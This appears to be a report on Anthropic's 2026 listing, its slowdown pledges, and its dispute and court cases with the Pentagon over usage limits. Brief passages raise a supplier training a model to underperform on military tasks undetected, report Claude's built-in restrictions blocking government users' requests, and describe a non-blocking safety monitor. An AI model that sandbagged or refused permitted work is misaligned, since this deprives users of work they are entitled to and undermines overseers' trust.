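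Anthropic also treats its public positions as a business risk. Its filing lists Amodei's personal reputation among the risk factors, and the company warns there that its dispute with the Pentagon could deter customers. A chief executive who warns of disaster may attract cautious customers and annoy officials, and now that the shares trade every day, he can see how the price moves after each warning.

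### Asking for a slowdown

In July 2026 an employee petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Amodei later wrote an essay supporting a slowdown, and by September both Anthropic and OpenAI had pledged to slow down. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* reports that the pledges worried some startups that buy the labs' models, but also alerted more people outside the industry to the risks.

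Anthropic still went ahead with its listing. Altman, by contrast, called a stock-market debut for OpenAI "ill-advised" (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*). Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic then said in its prospectus that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors do, but that it thinks the rest of the programme has to apply to the whole industry.

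This is consistent with the reasoning of version 3.0, and it is not hypocritical to want a rule that one would not follow alone, just as a person can vote for higher taxes without sending the government extra money. However, Anthropic has agreed to do the easy part alone and made the hard part depend on others, which is also what a company would do if it wanted credit for restraint without giving much up.

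Anthropic's actions towards a common rule are therefore better evidence of its sincerity than its refusal to slow down unilaterally. Amodei has asked for a regulator that could block his company's models, which counts in Anthropic's favour. The company could go further by naming the competitors it is waiting for and promising to slow by a stated amount if they agreed. The appendix to its scaling policy contains a promise of roughly this form, but it covers only highly capable models and lets Anthropic decide whether its competitors have met the conditions.

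Investors do not seem to have expected an expensive pause, because they paid more than the original price range for Anthropic's shares two months after the company pledged to slow down. Some may have thought that a slowdown would bind Anthropic's rivals equally and protect its lead, and others may not have believed it would happen.

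## Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2024 to 2026

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In February 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose, because it would not drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier from certain defence work. Anthropic's revenue kept growing at about the same pace, but other companies took over nearly all of its classified work.

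### From Palantir to a $200 million contract

In November 2024 Anthropic announced that it would supply Claude to defence and intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud service and Palantir, the company that had taken over Project Maven from Google. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Most of what outsiders know about the arrangement comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in August.

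The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave well, runs automatic checks that can intervene when someone misuses it, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov had weaker automatic checks. Its monitor gave each request a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

The usage policy had also loosened by January 2026, letting the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, collect some kinds of intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The policy had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans and could not directly see how the military used the model.

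Officials did not object to the bans at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to all three branches of the federal government.

If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million evenly over two years, it would have paid $25 million a quarter. That would have been 1.8% of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter when the agreement began, and about 0.15% a year later. The company did not need this contract to stay at the frontier. Amodei said it did the work because democracies should have powerful AI for their defence, though he may also have wanted goodwill in Washington.

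### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

The company had therefore relaxed its terms repeatedly for the same customer before it refused anything, a pattern that suggests mission drift. But it held to two limits even when doing so became expensive, which a company interested only in revenue would not have done.

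Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, argued about the bans by email from December 2025 to March 2026. A court released the emails at the end of June. Constantin (2026) finds in *Anthropic* that Amodei's position was consistent throughout. Amodei told Michael that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". A model could combine the location and browsing records that agencies already buy into a profile of almost anyone.

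He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human supervision, given how serious a mistake would be. The ban did not stop an officer from asking Claude to rank targets and then approving the strikes. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of allowing all lawful uses.

On January 9 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms in every AI contract. He met Amodei on February 24, the day Anthropic published the scaling policy that dropped its pause pledge. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the terms.

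Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Dow's lawyers had cited the same law when they argued that refusing to make napalm might be futile. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second implies that it is essential.

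Amodei refused publicly on February 26, saying the company could not accept the terms "in good conscience".

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon mainly argued, as Dow's president had about napalm, that a private company should not overrule the people's elected representatives on national defence. By this argument, Amodei, whom nobody elected, should not be able to forbid uses the law allows. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier that becomes essential to a mission and still reserves control over lawful uses.

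This argument is stronger for AI than for most military supplies because a model, unlike an artillery shell, can refuse a task. Staff also build their plans and habits around a tool, so they may have no quick substitute if it fails or if a lawyer decides that the contract forbids the next step.

Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the bans. But if a swarm of drones attacked a base and only an automatic defence could react fast enough, the commander couldn't wait for Anthropic to answer the phone.

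Officials also worried about what they could not inspect. Government lawyers argued in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them the way it evaluates hardware, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. A supplier that disapproved of a war could, in theory, train the next version of its model to do badly at certain military tasks, and tests might miss the change.

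The Pentagon buys AI from many companies, so if each set its own limits, an officer who used several models would have to follow several sets of rules. A single law would be easier to follow, and voters could get it changed.

### Anthropic's reply

In his statement of February 26, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He presented the limit on weapons as a judgment about the product. Similarly, an aircraft maker can refuse to approve a plane for speeds at which its wings might break off without interfering in foreign policy.

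The surveillance ban is harder to defend in this way. Anthropic had a technical worry that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but its main objection was that the law had fallen behind the technology. That is a political judgment, and Congress could have changed the law but had not.

A better defence of the surveillance ban is that a seller may decline a sale. Anthropic's refusal left the government free to use another company's model, or one of its own, for any lawful purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, and Hegseth said he had many to choose from. The democratic argument therefore gives the Pentagon a good reason to end the contract, but a poor one to punish the company afterwards.

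The fear that Anthropic might interfere during an operation had no technical basis. Lin's order describes undisputed evidence that the company can't see, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The model doesn't change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before deploying it. Lin also found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

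Still, the Pentagon had reason to dislike the clause, because an exception that requires a phone call is of little use in an emergency, even if the company intends to say yes. Anthropic could have met this objection by writing exceptions for immediate self-defence into the contract.

### February 27 and the week after

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk, and that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with it. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own classified agreement.

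The ban on business with contractors was by far the most dangerous measure to Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic's computing power, also sell to the military. Read literally, Hegseth's order would have cut Anthropic off from the computers that run Claude. The government later conceded that no statute gave him the authority to issue it.

Agencies acted quickly. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, the Treasury removed the company's models, and the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used Claude.

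The written justification came later, in a four-page memo dated March 2. Michael argued that Anthropic had become an unacceptable risk by insisting on terms stricter than the law, seeking a say in operations and turning hostile in the press. He added that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active operations. He was referring to one executive's comment to a software supplier, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

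Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The two sides may have been closer to agreement than they suggested publicly, though it is unclear which one was making concessions.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had used two different laws. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), one designation relied on a defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and the other on a broader supply-chain security law from 2018, 41 U.S.C. § 4713.

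| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2011 defence authorisation act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | March 26: blocked the designation for the time being | April 8: refused to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by 2 to 1 |

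The San Francisco case also covered Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on business with contractors.

In March, Lin rejected what she called the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. Michael replied that the administration still considered Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran's missile cities*.

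### Judge Lin's reasoning

Lin ruled in August that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. To win such a claim, a company must show that it spoke on a protected subject, that the government's action would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government can still win if it proves it would have done the same thing anyway.

The government said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly, but Lin was not persuaded. Anthropic had kept its two bans for two years while the Pentagon praised its work and gave it security clearances. The private negotiations were polite. Officials first mentioned a supply-chain risk after the dispute became public, and Michael's memo cited Anthropic's behaviour in the press as a reason for the decision.

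She also found that the designation did not fit the law. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system or secretly add unwanted functions. A supplier that openly insists on a contract term does neither. The law requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures, but the government discussed none in its papers. Pentagon rules also call for a risk assessment from the department's intelligence chief, but Michael wrote it himself while negotiating with the company.

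The government's account of the danger changed during the case. On March 17 Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later he wrote only about future updates. By the summer, government lawyers accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands, and argued mainly that the government could not trust Anthropic.

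Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, so the ruling did not force it to buy Claude. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reports that the government was expected to appeal.

### The D.C. Circuit's reasoning

The appeals court in Washington gave the military's judgment more weight from the start. When it refused in April to pause the second designation, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war (MeriTalk). At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in Anthropic were enough to justify the designation (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can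 Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

Katsas and Rao upheld the designation on September 25. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, summarises their reasons. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad. On free speech, the judges found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a term it considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. They also thought Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

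Katsas took seriously the risk that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause operations to fail, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). He concluded that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance such risks.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, explains that Henderson read the 2018 law narrowly, as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it. She thought the law's history suggested that it was aimed at hostile states, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

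The judges disagreed most about whether a supplier must intend harm to be designated. The majority's concern was real, because a model that refuses a task at the wrong moment is dangerous to a commander whatever its maker intended. But the same is true of every AI model trained to refuse some requests. If that danger were enough to justify a designation, the Pentagon could designate almost any AI company it had a dispute with. The refusal cited most in the government's papers also came from the commercial version of Claude, which a public health agency was using, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it.

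Politics may explain part of the split between the courts, since Joe Biden appointed Lin and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao. But it can't explain Henderson's dissent, because she is also a Republican appointee.

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it because the full court had reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018.

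The two rulings leave Anthropic excluded from much of the Pentagon's work but able to sell to other agencies. Contractors can't use Claude on defence contracts the designation covers but can use it for other customers. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* lists several such concessions by government lawyers about the first designation, which they interpreted much more narrowly than Hegseth had when he announced it.

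### What the refusal cost

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full sanctions could cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". The company made this forecast while asking for urgent help, and assumed that the sanctions would stay in force. Lin blocked most of them within a month.

Some of the damage to Anthropic's business was real. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were afraid or unsure about dealing with it. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. These customers were afraid of what the government might do next, which is different from losing faith in Anthropic's safety.

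By September the company was saying that the designation had cost it billions in lost business. Its accounts can't confirm or rule this out because they don't record lost sales, but they show that growth hardly changed. Fortune reported in November that revenue rose by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Working back from the third quarter's total gives about $11.5 billion for the second quarter and $4.7 billion for the first.

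Anthropic's revenue grew about 3.4 times between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, nearly all of it before the refusal, and about 3.6 times over the next two quarters. Demand for the product is the simplest explanation for both increases. OpenAI, which accepted the Pentagon's terms, also grew quickly.

Losing government customers and gaining others could have offset each other, but neither effect can have been large compared with the growth in demand. The comparison also can't show what the full sanctions would have done. The government made a similar mistake when it cited Anthropic's growth in April and June as evidence that the designation had done no harm. Lin gave that evidence little weight because her order was protecting the company at the time.

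### What the refusal brought in

Anthropic's quickest gain was a jump in downloads of the Claude app on the weekend after Trump's order. Some of the new users were leaving ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's decision to sign, and many others may have first heard of Claude through news of the dispute. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so a good week for the app could add only a little to its revenue.

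There are no public figures on whether more researchers applied to Anthropic or accepted its offers after the refusal. The best evidence of its standing with them is indirect. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, and 38 employees of major AI companies filed one in California. The second group argued that punishing Anthropic would discourage experts from debating the risks of AI. People rarely go to court to defend a competitor, so the refusal probably helped Anthropic's standing with the people it most wants to hire.

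Support also came from well outside the industry. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists about 15 outside briefs for Anthropic in the main stage of the appeal. The groups behind them include 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, Catholic theologians and technology trade associations. Thayer wrote the one brief that supported the government. Many of the groups backing Anthropic were defending free speech or fair treatment of contractors and may have had no view on its safety practices.

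Investors do not seem to have minded the dispute, since they paid more than the expected price for Anthropic's shares despite the warning about it in the prospectus.

### The export-control order of June 2026

On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Developers in India lost access overnight. The models returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

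The order threatened more money than the Pentagon contract was worth. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter averaged about $127 million a day, so the contract's $200 million ceiling equalled less than two days of sales. If the two models would have brought in a tenth of the company's revenue during the 19 days, withdrawing them put about $240 million at risk. The real loss may have been smaller, because customers could use older Claude models instead. But an order that lasted for months would have let rivals overtake the company.

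Political permission therefore matters much more to a frontier lab than income from defence contracts. Accepting military work may not secure that permission. Neither Anthropic's earlier work for the Pentagon nor OpenAI's agreement with it kept the government from restricting either lab's new models.

The government made a request to OpenAI but gave Anthropic an order. Bad relations could explain the difference, but so could timing, because Anthropic's models were already on sale. No public evidence shows that Commerce acted because of the Pentagon dispute. Lin's injunction was in force at the time but did not prevent the order because it covered only the February and March measures.

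The government also wanted Anthropic's first Mythos model. In April the company briefed officials on it, and Amodei had a White House meeting that Anthropic described as productive. News reports that month said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos while the department was in court defending its designation of Anthropic. Having a powerful model seems to have helped the company's standing more than two years of cooperation had.

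### Whether the limits held

Anthropic never agreed to give up its two limits, but nobody outside the government knows whether the military observed them while using Claude. The company could not see the military's requests, so Amodei could not say how the military had used Claude in connection with the strike that reportedly killed children. Even if the military observed both limits, it could still have used Claude for cyberattacks and for choosing targets that a person then approved.

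The Pentagon replaced Claude within months. In early March it told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about the start of September. According to Constantin, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said that month that about 90% of the classified AI work had moved to other suppliers and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of September. The military could keep using Claude during the change, so the refusal probably never left it without a model.

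This supports the replaceability argument, at least for a supplier that gives its customer time to leave. In June a presidential memo required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model the armed forces depend on. The memo addresses the Pentagon's fear of interference, but it also removes most of the leverage a supplier would need to enforce a limit after signing a contract.

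There is no public evidence that the military has since used another company's model for mass surveillance of Americans or in a fully autonomous weapon. OpenAI's contract contains weaker versions of both limits, and Google's reportedly does too. Anthropic may deserve some credit for these limits because it refused the Pentagon's terms. If every lab had quietly accepted them, OpenAI might not have strengthened its surveillance clause.
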